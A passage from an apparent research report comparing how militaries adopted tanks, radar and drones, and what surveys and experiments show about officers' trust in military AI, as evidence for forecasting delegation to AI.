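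A second force, formed in 1930, lasted about half a year. General Douglas MacArthur, the Army's new chief of staff, broke it up in 1931 for lack of money and transferred much of it to the cavalry. The law reserved tanks for the infantry, so the cavalry called its tanks "combat cars". In 1933 the 1st Cavalry Regiment gave up its horses and joined the mechanised troops at Fort Knox. Its men held funeral-like ceremonies before leaving Texas.

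*From Horses to Tanks* (Hayes, 2025) uses the historian Alexander Bielakowski's division of cavalry officers into four groups. Traditionalists defended the horse, modernisers such as Adna Chaffee wanted tanks, and pragmatists had no opinion or kept it to themselves. George Patton was in a category of his own because he publicly supported both sides. A count of published articles would have missed the pragmatists, who could accept the change once it looked inevitable. Surveys of officers' views on AI have the same problem if many officers are waiting to see which side wins.

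John Herr, who became chief of cavalry in 1938, accepted that mechanised troops had more firepower and mobility, but he refused to convert existing horse regiments. In exercises in August 1939, Chaffee's mechanised brigade did so well that its opponents directed up to half of their artillery against tanks. In October Herr asked for the brigade to be expanded into a full division and suggested that a much larger army might need four, but he insisted that the men come from outside the horse regiments.

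On 24 May 1940, as German tanks were overrunning northern France, Chaffee and other officers met in a high-school basement in Louisiana after an exercise. They agreed that the cavalry and infantry should lose control of mechanisation. Both branch chiefs were in the area, but nobody invited them. In June the chief of staff, George Marshall, decided to create a separate Armored Force under Chaffee, and it began work in July. In March 1942 Marshall's reorganisation of the army abolished the branch chiefs' posts.

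Nowowiejski (1994), in *Adaptation to Change*, concludes that the cavalry lost its say in mechanisation because its leaders moved too slowly. The Long Riders Guild Academic Foundation, a group of equestrian enthusiasts, defends Herr as someone who wanted horses and vehicles to work together under cavalry control. It blames his bad relationship with Marshall for the waste of some capable horse units. The units may have been capable, but this defence doesn't explain why Herr would not give up any of them.

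### How cavalrymen argued, and when they were right

In his 1958 study *The Horse Cavalry in the Twentieth Century*, Edward Katzenbach asked why horsemen survived so long after modern firearms seemed to make them obsolete. He argued that military reform slows in peacetime and that cavalrymen were defending their prestige as well as a way of fighting. But he treated them fairly. Hayes quotes his description of American cavalrymen as mounted infantry who rode into action, dismounted and fought on foot, which means they had already adapted to firearms.

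Cavalrymen most often argued that machines would replace the horse someday, but not yet. This was a reasonable forecast in the 1920s, when tanks were slow, used too much fuel and often broke down, and Britain expected to fight mainly in its empire. But cavalrymen seldom named a year or a level of performance at which they would change their minds, so they could repeat the argument as tanks improved.

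Cost was another good reason to wait. According to US Army figures from the 1930s, one armoured car cost as much as ten patrols of four horsemen, and one tank cost as much as a hundred. The difference mattered when the army had little money and no likely opponent with many tanks, but much less once Congress began paying for a large army in 1940.

Horses could cross some ground that stopped vehicles. During the first Louisiana exercise of September 1941, according to Hayes, tanks slid off roads and stuck in the mud while the horses coped well. The Soviet Union had almost 100 cavalry divisions in 1942, partly because it was short of tanks. But cavalrymen went too far when they concluded from the horse's advantage on difficult ground that an army needed mainly horses everywhere.

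Defenders of the cavalry also chose their historical examples selectively. Pulliam describes a 1920 article in *The Cavalry Journal* about a British charge in Palestine in 1917 that captured 1,096 prisoners. The charge did happen, and British, Canadian and Indian horsemen made at least 20 successful ones on the Western Front between 1915 and 1918. These cases show that a charge could work in the right conditions, but not how often it would work, because the list leaves out the failures.

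In their weakest arguments, defenders of the horse cavalry changed their reasons whenever the evidence changed. Brigadier General Hamilton Hawkins wrote in 1937 that light tanks could carry no more than half an inch of armour. A year later he acknowledged that some tanks had an inch, but argued that the extra weight would make them too slow. Herr blamed the poor showing of horse cavalry in the 1939 exercises on badly trained part-time soldiers from the National Guard.

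An exercise in November 1941 happened to test that excuse. Two regiments, one from the regular army and one from the National Guard, each had a horse squadron and a mechanised squadron. They exchanged squadrons so that one regiment had only vehicles and the other only horses, and each was half regular and half National Guard. The mechanised regiment did far better. This was only one comparison, and the mechanised regiment kept its regular-army headquarters, but it is stronger evidence than anything in the journals.

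Herr's refusal to convert horse regiments is the clearest sign that he was protecting his branch. He was willing to have more tanks as long as no horseman lost his post, whereas an officer who only doubted tanks would have opposed buying more. A forecaster could look for the same pattern among officers who welcome AI but insist on keeping every existing post.

### Britain's air defence

While the British army was arguing about tanks, the RAF built a new system of air defence in under six years. In February 1935 scientists showed that radio waves could detect a bomber in flight. In 1936 the RAF created Fighter Command, and pilots at Biggin Hill began practising interceptions directed from the ground. About 20 radar stations were operating along the coast when war began in 1939, and the system helped win the Battle of Britain the next summer.

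Posen credits civilian pressure, but the radar experiments, the new command and the Biggin Hill trials had all begun before the minister Thomas Inskip intervened in December 1937. The historian John Ferris gives most of the credit to airmen. He argues that the RAF kept and improved a network of observers, telephone lines and control rooms that had defended London in the First World War. On his account, radar gave an existing organisation much better information.

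Ferris's argument helps explain why the change was so fast. The RAF did not have to abolish a branch or create a chain of command. Fighter pilots gave up some freedom to decide where to look for the enemy, but they still decided how to attack. Civilians also contributed more than money. The scientist Henry Tizard led the outside committee that encouraged work on radar, and Inskip's decision gave the controllers more fighters to direct. The case therefore fits the weaker version of Posen's theory, in which civilians speed change up.

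### Dates and scores

The dates below depend partly on judgement. For the armies, the transfer of authority means the point when commanders of armoured forces could direct a main attack instead of supporting other branches, and for air defence, the point when ground controllers directed pilots to the enemy.

| Case | First workable technology | First career path | Change of doctrine | Transfer of authority |
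|---|---|---|---|---|
| British army | 1916 | 1923, with few senior posts | From 1935, incomplete | Incomplete in 1942 |
| French army | 1917 | About 1935, within the cavalry | Not before the defeat of 1940 | Not before the defeat of 1940 |
| German army | 1918, then banned | 1935 | 1935–40 | Partly in 1940; more fully in late 1941 |
| American army | 1918 | 1933 within the cavalry; a separate force in 1940 | 1940–41 | 1940–42 |
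| British air defence | 1935 | 1936 | 1937 | By 1940 |

The next table scores the theories on whether they would have helped someone predict each result.

| Theory | British army | French army | German army | American army | British air defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian pressure | Partly | Against | Partly | Partly | Mostly fits |
| Promotion path | Against | Fits | Partly | Partly | Partly |
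| Rivalry between services | Against | Little evidence | Little evidence | Partly | Against |
| Culture | Partly | Disputed | Fits | Against | Against |
| Change from below | Little evidence | Little evidence | Little evidence | Little evidence | Little evidence |
| Adoption capacity | Partly | Partly | Fits | Partly | Fits |

Civilian pressure has a mixed record. Hitler supported tanks, but German officers had begun preparing for them before he took power. French politicians rejected Charles de Gaulle's proposal for a professional armoured corps, partly because they distrusted professional soldiers. In the United States, a civilian ordered the first experiment and a general made the decisive change. Woolley's *Creating the Modern Army* describes civilian and military leaders working together, which fits the American case better than the idea that politicians overruled soldiers.

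Tanks fit Rosen's claim that change depends on new routes to senior rank less well than carriers do. Britain gave tank officers their own corps twelve years before Germany formed its armoured divisions, but still fell behind. The expected delay of a generation did not occur either. Germany went from its first armoured divisions to a decisive campaign in under five years, and the United States sent armoured divisions into battle about two years after creating the Armored Force. Both drew experienced officers from older branches, and a military that can retrain its existing officers does not need to wait for lieutenants to become generals.

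Most of the rivalry was between branches of the same army, which the theory covers less directly. Competition made British tank officers and cavalrymen less willing to work together. In the United States it helped a little, because Herr became more willing to expand mechanised cavalry when he feared Chaffee would take it into a separate corps. The RAF changed quickly although no other service was close to taking over Britain's air defence.

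Culture explains the German case well but not why the American cavalry produced both Chaffee and Herr. It also wrongly predicts that the RAF, whose leaders believed in bombers, would neglect radar. Adoption capacity explains these cases somewhat better. Germany had to rebuild its armoured forces from almost nothing, so fewer officers had posts to defend, and the RAF could fit radar into an organisation it already had. Wealth alone predicted little, since the United States was the richest of the four countries and among the last to form armoured divisions.

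### Money, threat and resistance

It is hard to tell what sped up mechanisation in the late 1930s and 1940, because several possible causes coincided. In the summer of 1940 Germany defeated France, Congress voted huge sums for defence, and Marshall took control of tanks away from the branch chiefs. Any of these events might have produced an American armoured force. In Britain, fear of Germany and spending on weapons rose together in the late 1930s, while open opposition to mechanisation faded.

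Statisticians call this problem collinearity. Suppose a researcher estimates the separate effects of threat and spending on the speed of mechanisation, and the correlation between the two is *r*. The variance of each estimate is then larger than it would be with unrelated causes by this factor:

1 / (1 − *r*²)

If *r* is 0.95, the factor is about 10, so the researcher would need about ten times as many cases for the same precision, but there are only four armies here.

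Comparisons within a country give better evidence. The French cavalry and infantry faced the same threat under the same defence ministry, yet they used tanks differently. Their traditional tasks explain that difference better than money or fear. The British army and the RAF are a poorer comparison, because the government prioritised funding for air defence and voters feared bombing more than another land war in France.

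It also helps to ask what stopped a particular proposal. After exercises in 1936, American officers wanted to revive a disbanded regiment for the mechanised brigade, which would have taken few men from the horse cavalry. Congress stopped the plan by refusing to fund it. By late 1939 the army was preparing to expand and Herr himself wanted more mechanised units, but his refusal to release any horsemen had become an obstacle of its own.

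Tank budgets also depended partly on resistance, because branch chiefs advised on what their branches should buy. If a chief asks for horses and receives no tanks, the accounts will show a shortage of tanks but not the reason for it. A study that compared only armies with equal tank budgets would therefore miss some of the effect of resistance.

A forecaster can treat threat, money and fading resistance as a single factor as long as they change together. The forecast becomes unreliable when they don't, for example if an army feels threatened but its budget falls. With AI, money may be the first to stop moving with the other two. Copying a targeting program costs far less than equipping an armoured division, so a tight budget should delay adoption less, but officers would still have reasons to protect their posts.

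## Drones in the American armed services

Drones take the pilot out of the aircraft, whereas cavalrymen who moved to tanks still rode into battle. Pilots have led the US Air Force since it became a separate service in 1947, and the common account is that they held drones back for decades to protect their jobs and way of life. Critics call this the "white scarf syndrome". If this account is right, forecasters should expect long delays whenever a machine threatens the work that gives a service its identity.

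The account is plausible. The Air Force flew reconnaissance drones throughout the Vietnam War, but it disbanded its drone group in 1979 and had no reconnaissance drones of its own in the 1991 Gulf War. In 2008 Defense Secretary Robert Gates, a former director of the CIA, complained that the Air Force had refused in 1992 to share the cost of a pilotless aircraft.

### Who paid for the early drones

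Ehrhard (2010), in *Air Force UAVs*, used declassified documents and interviews to test the common account that pilots obstructed drones. He found no cases "of any consequence". He blames most of the cancellations on cost, immature technology and competition from satellites and crewed aircraft.

Between 1960 and 2000 the intelligence budget supplied more than 40% of American spending on drones, twice as much as the next largest contributor. Much of the money went through the National Reconnaissance Office, a secret agency that developed spy satellites and aircraft. Because Air Force officers managed the agency's drone programmes and Air Force crews flew the drones, Ehrhard thinks the service's contribution was arguably above 60%. The Air Force also spent its own money, and in 1974 it requested almost $40 million for drone research, 97% of the total requested by all the services and the Pentagon's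 research agency, DARPA.

The main result was the Lightning Bug, a jet-powered target drone that engineers had fitted with cameras. A transport aircraft launched it from under a wing, and after the mission a helicopter caught it as it came down by parachute. In December 1972, when cloud covered North Vietnam during a major bombing campaign, the Air Force flew 77 missions with drones and only 12 with crewed RF-4C jets to photograph the damage. It also used drones for tasks it would never have given a pilot. In February 1966 a crew sent one to be shot down by a Soviet-built missile, so that the drone's sensors could transmit the missile's guidance and fuse signals before the explosion. American engineers used the data to build jammers.

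Some pilots did object. In 1962 the general in charge of Tactical Air Command, which ran the fighters, reportedly said he "wanted no part of unmanned aircraft". John Ryan, a bomber general, went to see a Lightning Bug only because his superior had ordered him to. He touched it and flew home. But Ryan changed his mind as the drones proved useful in Vietnam, and he oversaw a large expansion of drone development as chief of staff from 1969 to 1973. Fighter generals changed their minds too. They spent years trying to take the drones from the bomber generals of Strategic Air Command, and succeeded in 1976.

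### Why the programmes ended

Three years after the fighter generals won control, every drone programme they had taken over had ended. The table shows what ended some of the main projects Ehrhard studied.

| Programme | Purpose | Why it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Red Wagon, 1961 | Photographing the Soviet Union | Air Force leaders approved it, but a civilian official withheld the money to protect a crewed spy plane |
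| D-21, 1971 | Photographing Chinese nuclear sites at high speed | None of its four missions returned any film, and President Nixon stopped flights over China |
| Compass Arrow, 1974 | Photographing Chinese nuclear sites from high altitude | The cost rose from $35 million to $250 million, and the flights over China stopped before its first mission |
| Compass Dwell, 1973 | Watching Soviet-bloc forces in Europe | European air traffic authorities would not clear it to fly, and the Air Force wanted a higher-flying design |
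| Compass Cope, 1977 | The same task from higher altitude | Development costs doubled, two aircraft crashed, and the crewed U-2 could carry more |
| BGM-34C, late 1970s | Reconnaissance, jamming and attack in Europe | It was expensive to operate, and an arms treaty would have counted it as a cruise missile |
| Advanced Airborne Reconnaissance System, 1992 | Tracking Soviet mobile missiles | One version cost more than $1 billion per aircraft, and the Soviet Union collapsed |

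The BGM-34C shows how poorly drones compared with crewed aircraft. Planners estimated that a unit able to fly 18 jamming missions a day would cost about $35 million a year to run. A wing of 72 F-4 fighters cost $25 million and could fly hundreds of missions a day. Ground crews needed 24 hours to prepare a drone for its next flight, compared with three hours for an A-10 attack aircraft. The drone's high cost and slow turnaround would have given even a service with no pilots' jobs to protect a reason to cancel it.

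Ehrhard had reason to favor the Air Force, since he served in it for 26 years and was advising its chief of staff when the study appeared. But he also reports facts that embarrass the service, such as its mismanagement of a camera system for a later drone.

Officers can hold a technology back without opposing it, through the standards they set. One Compass Dwell prototype flew for almost 28 hours in the early 1970s, using a propeller and an ordinary runway. Ehrhard calls the programme the only precedent for the Predator, the slow, long-endurance drone that succeeded in the 1990s, and says Compass Dwell's design did not fit the Air Force's image of a futuristic aircraft. A preference for speed and altitude may have delayed the most useful type of drone, and a search for generals who obstructed drones would miss that preference. However, the Global Positioning System (GPS) did not yet exist,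 so a Predator built in 1973 would have struggled to report exactly what it was looking at.

The objection to the Advanced Airborne Reconnaissance System was that it would fly itself, with nobody controlling it from moment to moment. Air Force officials reportedly insisted that the prototype carry a pilot and that the final version have room for a two-seat cockpit. This was reasonable caution with an aircraft that cost more than $1 billion. The preface to Ehrhard's study suggests that this may have been the programme Gates had in mind. If so, the Air Force refused to pay for an extremely expensive aircraft that had just lost its main target, and that refusal is weak evidence of its attitude to cheaper drones.

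### Missiles that pilots accepted and one they resisted

In the 1950s intercontinental ballistic missiles threatened bomber pilots' jobs far more than any drone did, because they could deliver nuclear weapons, the bomber's central task. In 1962 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara called for missiles to replace almost all of the roughly 700 B-52 bombers. Yet a bomber pilot, Bernard Schriever, led the missile programme, and successive heads of Strategic Air Command maintained and improved the missile force. Ehrhard argues that airmen who had fought for an independent service did not want another service to control such weapons.

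Caitlin Lee, a political scientist at RAND, points instead to a large literature on the Air Force's cultural resistance to the ballistic missile. The dates partly support both sides. The Air Force cancelled an early long-range missile project in 1947 and gave such weapons low priority until 1954, when the civilian official Trevor Gardner and a committee of scientists pressed for a crash programme. The first Atlas missiles entered service in 1959. Pilots built the missile force quickly, but only after civilians and fear of the Soviet Union had made it urgent.

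Ehrhard describes one case that fits his argument less well, the air-launched cruise missile of the 1970s. The Air Force resisted this missile because it competed with the planned B-1 bomber. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger wanted it as a bargaining chip in arms talks, and President Jimmy Carter later cancelled the B-1 in favour of B-52s that carried cruise missiles. Pilots seem to have accepted unmanned weapons that brought the service missions and money, but to have resisted one that threatened a new bomber. A forecaster should therefore ask which existing programme would lose funding to an AI system.

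### The Predator, 1994 to 2001

In 1993 civilians at the Pentagon, with support from Congress, moved control of the budgets for all the services' reconnaissance aircraft to a new Defense Airborne Reconnaissance Office. Ehrhard likens their reasoning to Barry Posen's theory that militaries rarely change without civilian intervention. The office alienated the services and then Congress, and closed in 1998. Ehrhard sees this episode as proof that a service must have a say in the design of its own weapons. But he concedes that the Predator, which the office funded, would never have existed if the services had been in charge.

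The Predator first flew on 3 July 1994. According to *Predator's Big Safari* (Whittle, 2011), it weighed less than a small car, had a four-cylinder engine and cruised at about 80 knots. But it could watch one place for a day at a time, fix its position by satellite and send live video over a satellite link. A year after its first flight, an Army-led unit was flying it over Bosnia, after the Air Force and the Navy had declined to take charge of those operations.

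General Ronald Fogleman, who became the Air Force's chief of staff in October 1994, changed its position. He had flown alongside reconnaissance jets in Vietnam, and he worried that the last of those jets were about to leave service. In July 1995, before the Pentagon had decided which service would get the Predator, he set up a squadron to fly it. Defense Secretary William Perry gave the Air Force responsibility for operating the Predator in April 1996, and Congress gave the Air Force control of the drone's development the following year.

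Rivalry between the services also influenced Fogleman. The Army was the most likely alternative owner of the Predator, and it was crashing its Hunter drones at an alarming rate. Fogleman told Ehrhard that the Army would ruin the Predator. He assigned experienced pilots to it and said that "if Predator fails, it won't be because of our pilots".

During the Kosovo war in 1999, commanders could see Serbian tanks on the Predator drone's video, but they had to guide attacking pilots to them by describing the terrain. On 14 April the Air Force ordered engineers to add a laser within three weeks so that the drone's crew could mark targets. On 21 June 2000 General John Jumper, who commanded the Air Force's combat aircraft, ordered the same engineers to arm the Predator with Hellfire missiles. The Predator carried out its first strike in Afghanistan on 7 October 2001, less than sixteen months later.

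The CIA's search for Osama bin Laden added to the pressure. In the autumn of 2000, operators of unarmed Predators twice thought they had found him, but the government could not organise a strike in time. Vincent (2019), in *Innovation, technology and security*, describes the drone's development as an uncertain process shaped by institutions, technology and outside events. This fits the dates better than the idea that the September 2001 attacks created the armed drone, though the attacks did give the government a reason to use it at once and then to buy many more.

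Ehrhard failed to foresee this. In a doctoral dissertation published in June 2000, the month of Jumper's order, he wrote that the Predator's "long-term viability remains in question". He also thought drones could not take on attack missions until they were as reliable as crewed aircraft. He probably knew more about the history of American drones than anyone, and he was right that the Predator was unreliable. But commanders wanted an aircraft that could follow someone for hours and then strike, and accepted frequent crashes to get one. Forecasters who wait for AI to match officers on every measure could make the same mistake.

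### Expansion under pressure

By 2008 the American military had more than 5,000 drones, which Gates said was 25 times as many as in 2001. Most were small aircraft that troops used to look over the next hill. In April 2008 Gates said publicly that the Air Force was still doing too little for the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, and he set up a task force to send more surveillance aircraft to both countries.

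That June Gates removed the Air Force's civilian secretary and its chief of staff. Grant (2020), in *Military Innovation in the Third Age of U.S. Unmanned Aviation, 1991–2015*, writes that the dismissals changed how the military adopted drones. Gates's official reason was the Air Force's careless handling of nuclear weapons, so the dispute over drones was at most one cause of the dismissals. The drone fleet had also been growing for years before them. The episode is good evidence that a defence secretary can speed up the use of a system that already works, but not that he can make a service accept an untested one.

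Congress had been pushing too. Lee notes that it routinely gave the Air Force money for more Predators than the service had requested.

Drone pilots' career prospects changed much later. Commanding a wing is usually a major step towards becoming a general, but Lee found that until the Air Force began looking for additional bases in 2016, drone pilots could hope to command only one, at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. In 2019 government auditors reported that promotion rates for drone pilots had improved, but by then the Air Force had already replaced the Predator with a larger drone, the Reaper.

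This order of events counts against Stephen Rosen's theory that new methods depend on new routes to senior rank. The Air Force could expand its drone force before creating such a route because it took pilots from other aircraft, much as the German and American armies took officers for their tank divisions from older branches. Rosen's theory may still explain why drone crews had low status for so long.

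### Culture, usefulness or belief

There are three rival alternatives to the white scarf account. Lee attributes the Air Force's "uneven and halting" use of the Predator to competing cultural norms. On this view, culture can both promote and obstruct an innovation. For example, a service that admires both new technology and pilots might pay for drones but give their crews little prestige. Lee also argues that scholars can test culture as a cause the same way they test any other.

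Such a test is hard to pass because, if one norm favours drones and another opposes them, a scholar can explain any outcome by saying afterwards which norm was stronger. Lee points out that the Air Force's use of drones declined when control passed from the bomber command to the fighter command in 1976. The loss of money explains this decline better than the culture of fighter pilots does. The National Reconnaissance Office had stopped paying for drones two years earlier, and Ehrhard found that the fighter command vigorously opposed the final cuts.

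Grant, an Air Force officer writing at the Naval Postgraduate School, compared five Air Force and five Navy programmes between 1991 and 2015. He sorted them by how capable the aircraft were.

| Capability | Air Force | Navy |
|---|---|---|
| High | DarkStar, X-45 | X-47, UCLASS |
| Medium | Global Hawk, Reaper | Fire Scout, Triton |
| Low | Predator | Pioneer |

For each programme, he used documents and interviews to trace the decisions that led to adoption or rejection, then compared the ten programmes. He wanted to know why the services lacked the most capable drones even though they had the money and, in his view, mature technology. These drones included stealthy jets meant to attack defended targets or operate from aircraft carriers, work that crewed fighters already did.

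Grant found that the services adopted a drone when it had steady funding and solved a military problem that existing systems did not. Ideas and culture made adoption more or less likely but did not decide it. He also concluded that civilians no longer have overwhelming influence over what the services adopt. This seems to conflict with his account of the 2008 dismissals, but both could be true if civilians can increase the number of simple drones during a war but cannot make a service accept an advanced drone that competes with its main aircraft.

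The comparison is stronger than a study of the Predator alone because it includes failures. Its weak point is the idea of a capability gap, because officers help decide what counts as one. If admirals believe crewed jets can do a job, their records will show no need for a drone, and a researcher may mistake a cultural preference for a practical judgment. Grant's two conditions are still the most useful for forecasting, because outsiders can look for an unsolved problem and several years of stable funding before a service decides.

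In a 2025 book, Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald explain the American military's adoption of drones mainly by people's beliefs. According to *The Hand Behind Unmanned*, a review of the book in Strategic Studies Quarterly, they describe a contest between two groups. One believed that information technology was causing a military revolution and wanted weapons that could find and destroy targets faster. Its best-known figure was Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment. The other group wanted above all to keep American troops out of danger. The first group gained the advantage after missiles did well in the Gulf War of 1991. After 2001, long wars against insurgents favoured precise drones that put no crew at risk.

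Contrary to the white scarf account, Schneider and Macdonald also argue that the Air Force took on drone missions because it was insecure about its status as an independent service and wanted to remain important in the wars of the day. This fits Fogleman's fear of the Army and the earlier decision to keep control of ballistic missiles. It also helps to explain why, in Schneider and Macdonald's view, spending on drones for counterterrorism left the United States short of mines, missiles and other weapons for a war with a major power.

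The reviewer for Strategic Studies Quarterly doubted the book's account of the causes. The book credits individual champions with guiding money towards the technologies they favoured, but those champions succeeded only when a war made their ideas attractive, so the wars may have mattered more than the champions did. Knowing what influential officials believe about AI therefore helps a forecaster predict which systems they will buy if a crisis comes, but not when it will come.

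### A pilot in another place

On the first night of the war in Afghanistan, a crew in a ground station in the car park of the CIA's headquarters in Virginia fired a missile from a Predator drone. The crew had followed a group of men who they believed included the Taliban leader Mullah Omar. General Tommy Franks, who commanded the American campaign, ordered the shot. People found the target, judged who it was, decided to fire and guided the missile with a laser.

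Flying an aircraft remotely changes where the pilot sits, but a person still makes the decisions. The Predator of 2001 was below the first level of the four-level scale of delegation, because no AI interpreted the video its crew received. Its first strike was much like one from a crewed aircraft in law and in the chain of command, so the Air Force did not need to settle who would answer for a machine's mistake. The seven years between the Predator's first flight and its first strike therefore show how fast a service accepted remote flying, but not how fast it will let software choose targets, since that is likely to meet additional objections.

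The services did delegate some flying. Global Hawk could take off, navigate and land by itself. The Army's Gray Eagle, made by the same company as the Predator, also lands automatically, and enlisted soldiers operate it. Air Force pilots continued to land the Predator by hand from the ground, even though accidents were common. The two services made different choices about closely related aircraft, which suggests that the pilots' view of their own skill did affect the narrower decision of whether to automate landing. But the Army bought its aircraft later, when automatic landing was more mature.

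### Ukraine since 2022

Drones can spread much faster when a country is fighting for survival, as they did in Ukraine. When Russia invaded in February 2022, Ukraine had a few dozen large Turkish armed drones, and volunteers were supplying small commercial ones. By 2023 its units were using large numbers of first-person-view drones, which an operator wearing video goggles flies into the target. In February 2024, two years after the invasion, President Volodymyr Zelensky ordered the creation of a separate branch for unmanned systems, which the United States still did not have thirty years after the Predator first flew.

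Ukraine's defence ministry bought more than 1.5 million drones in 2024 and planned to buy about 4.5 million first-person-view drones in 2025. In February 2025, researchers at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated that small drones accounted for 60–70% of the Russian equipment that Ukraine damaged or destroyed, and that 60–80% of Ukraine's first-person-view drones failed to reach their targets. These drones spread despite the failures because a typical one cost only several hundred dollars and Ukraine's army was short of artillery shells.

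Ukrainian drone numbers are not directly comparable with American ones, because most Ukrainian drones are closer to ammunition than to aircraft and units use them up within weeks. It is fairer to compare how the two militaries changed their organisation. Ukrainian units improvised first, and the government then supplied money, training and a chain of command within about two years. The new branch did not replace an older one, and it threatened few officers' careers.

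The table gives the four dates for three cases. The dates for careers and doctrine are approximate, and the last column refers to decisions about whom or what to attack.

| Case | First workable technology | First career path | Change of doctrine | Transfer of authority to the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force drones of the Vietnam era | 1962 | None | None before 1979 | None |
| Predator and Reaper | 1994 | From about 2016, with few senior posts | After 2001 | None |
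| Small Ukrainian drones | 2022 | 2024 | By 2024 | Not required; an operator normally chooses the target |

Ukraine's rapid adoption of drones is therefore also mainly evidence about how quickly militaries adopt remotely flown machines. But the war has created a practical reason to delegate more to software, because jamming can cut the link between a drone and its operator. If the link fails, some drones can now keep following a target the operator has already chosen. An army that already owns these drones could go further and let software choose the target too, without buying a new fleet.

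## What officers say about AI and how they use its advice

Historians of the aircraft carrier and the tank had to infer officers' resistance from budgets, journals and promotion lists. To study resistance to AI, researchers can ask serving officers what they think, or give them a machine's advice and record how they use it. If these responses predicted delegation, a forecaster could track resistance every year instead of waiting for doctrine to change.

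### A benchmark from 2000

Around 2000 the American military was debating whether precision weapons, sensors and computer networks would transform war. Mahnken and FitzSimonds (2003), in *The Limits of Transformation*, surveyed 1,916 people, nearly all of them officers, at seven military colleges. Most respondents (85%) agreed that forces with information-age technology and methods would have a substantial edge over forces without them. Only 47% agreed that the American military had to change its approach radically to stay competitive, and 41% disagreed. 77% disagreed that their own service should cut its forces to pay for new methods.

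Mahnken and FitzSimonds (2003), in *Revolutionary Ambivalence*, concluded that officers were open to change in the abstract but not to changes that would devalue their dominant weapons. Self-interest may explain this, but officers could also reasonably object to doing the same work with fewer troops, since the statement about cuts did not offer to reduce the services' missions. Officers did show some loyalty to their branches, however. In the Army's tank branch, 72% thought armoured units would matter as much in 2020 as in 2000, compared with 51% of all respondents.

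A second survey in late 2002 covered more than 2,500 officers. Mahnken and FitzSimonds (2004), in *Tread-Heads or Technophiles?*, found that the share of Army officers who expected new methods to make decisive victories easier had risen from 56% to 92%. They think the quick defeat of the Taliban in Afghanistan probably caused the rise. But Marine officers had seen the same war, and the share who wanted radical change fell from 56% to 42%. The two surveys reached different people, and the second was online instead of on paper, so part of each shift may come from who answered, though that is unlikely to explain a rise of 36 percentage points.

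The officers were also poor forecasters of their own service. In 2002, 63% of Army respondents thought that smaller, networked vehicles would probably replace main battle tanks such as the Abrams by 2020. In 2009, the Pentagon cancelled the programme to build those vehicles, and the Army still relied on the Abrams in 2020.

### Australian officers and their earlier software

In 2020 Neads and colleagues interviewed 17 Australian Army officers and one defence official about using AI in command and control, which covers planning operations and directing units. They chose people from varied roles to capture a wide range of opinion. Most interviewees accepted that AI could speed up planning, for example by analysing terrain. Many doubted that commanders could trust software they did not understand, and some feared that the army would use AI to save on staff and leave officers only the tasks machines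 could not yet do.

Supporters and sceptics both argued from their experience of earlier digital systems. The army had spent two decades introducing digital radios and a battle management system, which shows commanders where their units are. The radios often carried too little data, so the positions on the screen lagged behind the real ones and could mislead. Some officers switched the system off. One officer described a major 2017 exercise in which the commander ordered his headquarters to use it. The staff could not make it work properly, so they briefed him from it and did the real work another way.

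Neads and colleagues use such evidence to build a theory of gradual change. Officers who have lived through the same reforms come to agree on what went wrong and what the next system should fix. Contact with allied armies that had similar troubles strengthens the agreement. The army then chooses steps that fit this consensus and provoke little opposition. In 2021, for instance, it announced a project with Microsoft to turn spoken radio messages into text, because units in close combat still relied on voice radio.

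The theory usefully corrects the idea that every major change needs a fight. It also treats officers' doubts as honest disagreement about an uncertain future, which is how those doubts would have looked at the time. But it doesn't predict what officers will agree on. Officers whose last three systems failed could just as easily agree to avoid relying on the next one.

Interviewees also agreed mostly on aims, such as making decisions faster. Many complained that digital systems had swollen headquarters and encouraged generals to micromanage. They were most divided over using AI in command. "Commanders are not comfortable if the decision-making process is not theirs," one said. Software that transcribes radio messages only gives officers information, so their acceptance of it is weak evidence that they would accept AI that recommends or carries out an attack. Interviewing the same officers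 again after the army had tried such a system would be a better test.

### Features that raise trust

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, tested which features of a military AI system make officers trust it. He defines trust as deciding to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably. In October 2023 he ran a conjoint experiment at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, whose students include many future generals and admirals. In a conjoint experiment, each person rates several descriptions in which many features vary at random, so the researcher can estimate the effect of each feature separately.

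Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI technology that the US Army uses in a large war. The descriptions differed in nine features, including the system's precision, its independence from human control and the number of civilians killed. The officers rated their trust from 1 to 5, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. In an article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, he says nearly 100 officers gave more than 800 ratings.

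The table gives the main effects, each of which is the difference between two average trust scores. For example, trust averaged 0.59 for systems described as fully autonomous and 0.68 for systems described as sharing control with a person. Full autonomy lowered trust by 0.09, or about a third of a point on the original five-point scale.

| Feature | Compared with | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|
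| Highest number of civilian deaths | 0–2 deaths | −0.31 |
| Maximum precision | Moderate precision | +0.11 |
| International regulation | No regulation | +0.09 |
| Full autonomy | Control shared with a person | −0.09 |
| Collecting intelligence | Carrying out strikes | +0.07 |
| High contribution to the mission | Medium contribution | +0.05 |

Civilian deaths affected officers' trust more than any other factor, and over three times as much as full autonomy. Officers especially disliked the combination of full autonomy and strikes, which lowered trust by 0.12. But they also trusted manually operated systems less than those with shared control, so more human control did not always increase trust. Whether China or Russia had adopted the same technology made no clear difference to officers' trust, though fear of falling behind may still lead governments to buy AI.

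Even the fully autonomous systems scored 0.59 on average, above the midpoint of the scale. Many officers objected strongly in their written comments, and one wrote that AI "should not have the final GO/NOGO decision". The comments alone suggest much firmer resistance than the scores do.

Some of the smaller effects may be chance. Lushenko counts a result as significant if it would arise less than 10% of the time without a real effect, so about two out of twenty features that had no effect would still pass. The results for precision, autonomy and civilian deaths pass a much stricter test. Lushenko presents the experiment as evidence about AI in strategic decisions, such as how to manage a crisis, but the officers rated a technology that an army was using in the field. He argues that the same attitudes probably apply at both levels, but this remains to be tested. An officer might trust a drone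 to find a tank and still reject a program's advice on whether to escalate a war.

A month later Lushenko ran the experiment with nearly 500 cadets training to become officers at universities across the United States. They trusted AI more than the senior officers did, and they were more willing to accept less precise systems, especially ones that contributed a lot to the mission. The difference may reflect their generation, in which case trust will rise as they are promoted, or their inexperience, in which case they may become as wary as today's colonels by the time they hold the same posts. Researchers would have to follow the same cadets for years to find out which explanation is right.

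### Surveys outside the American war colleges

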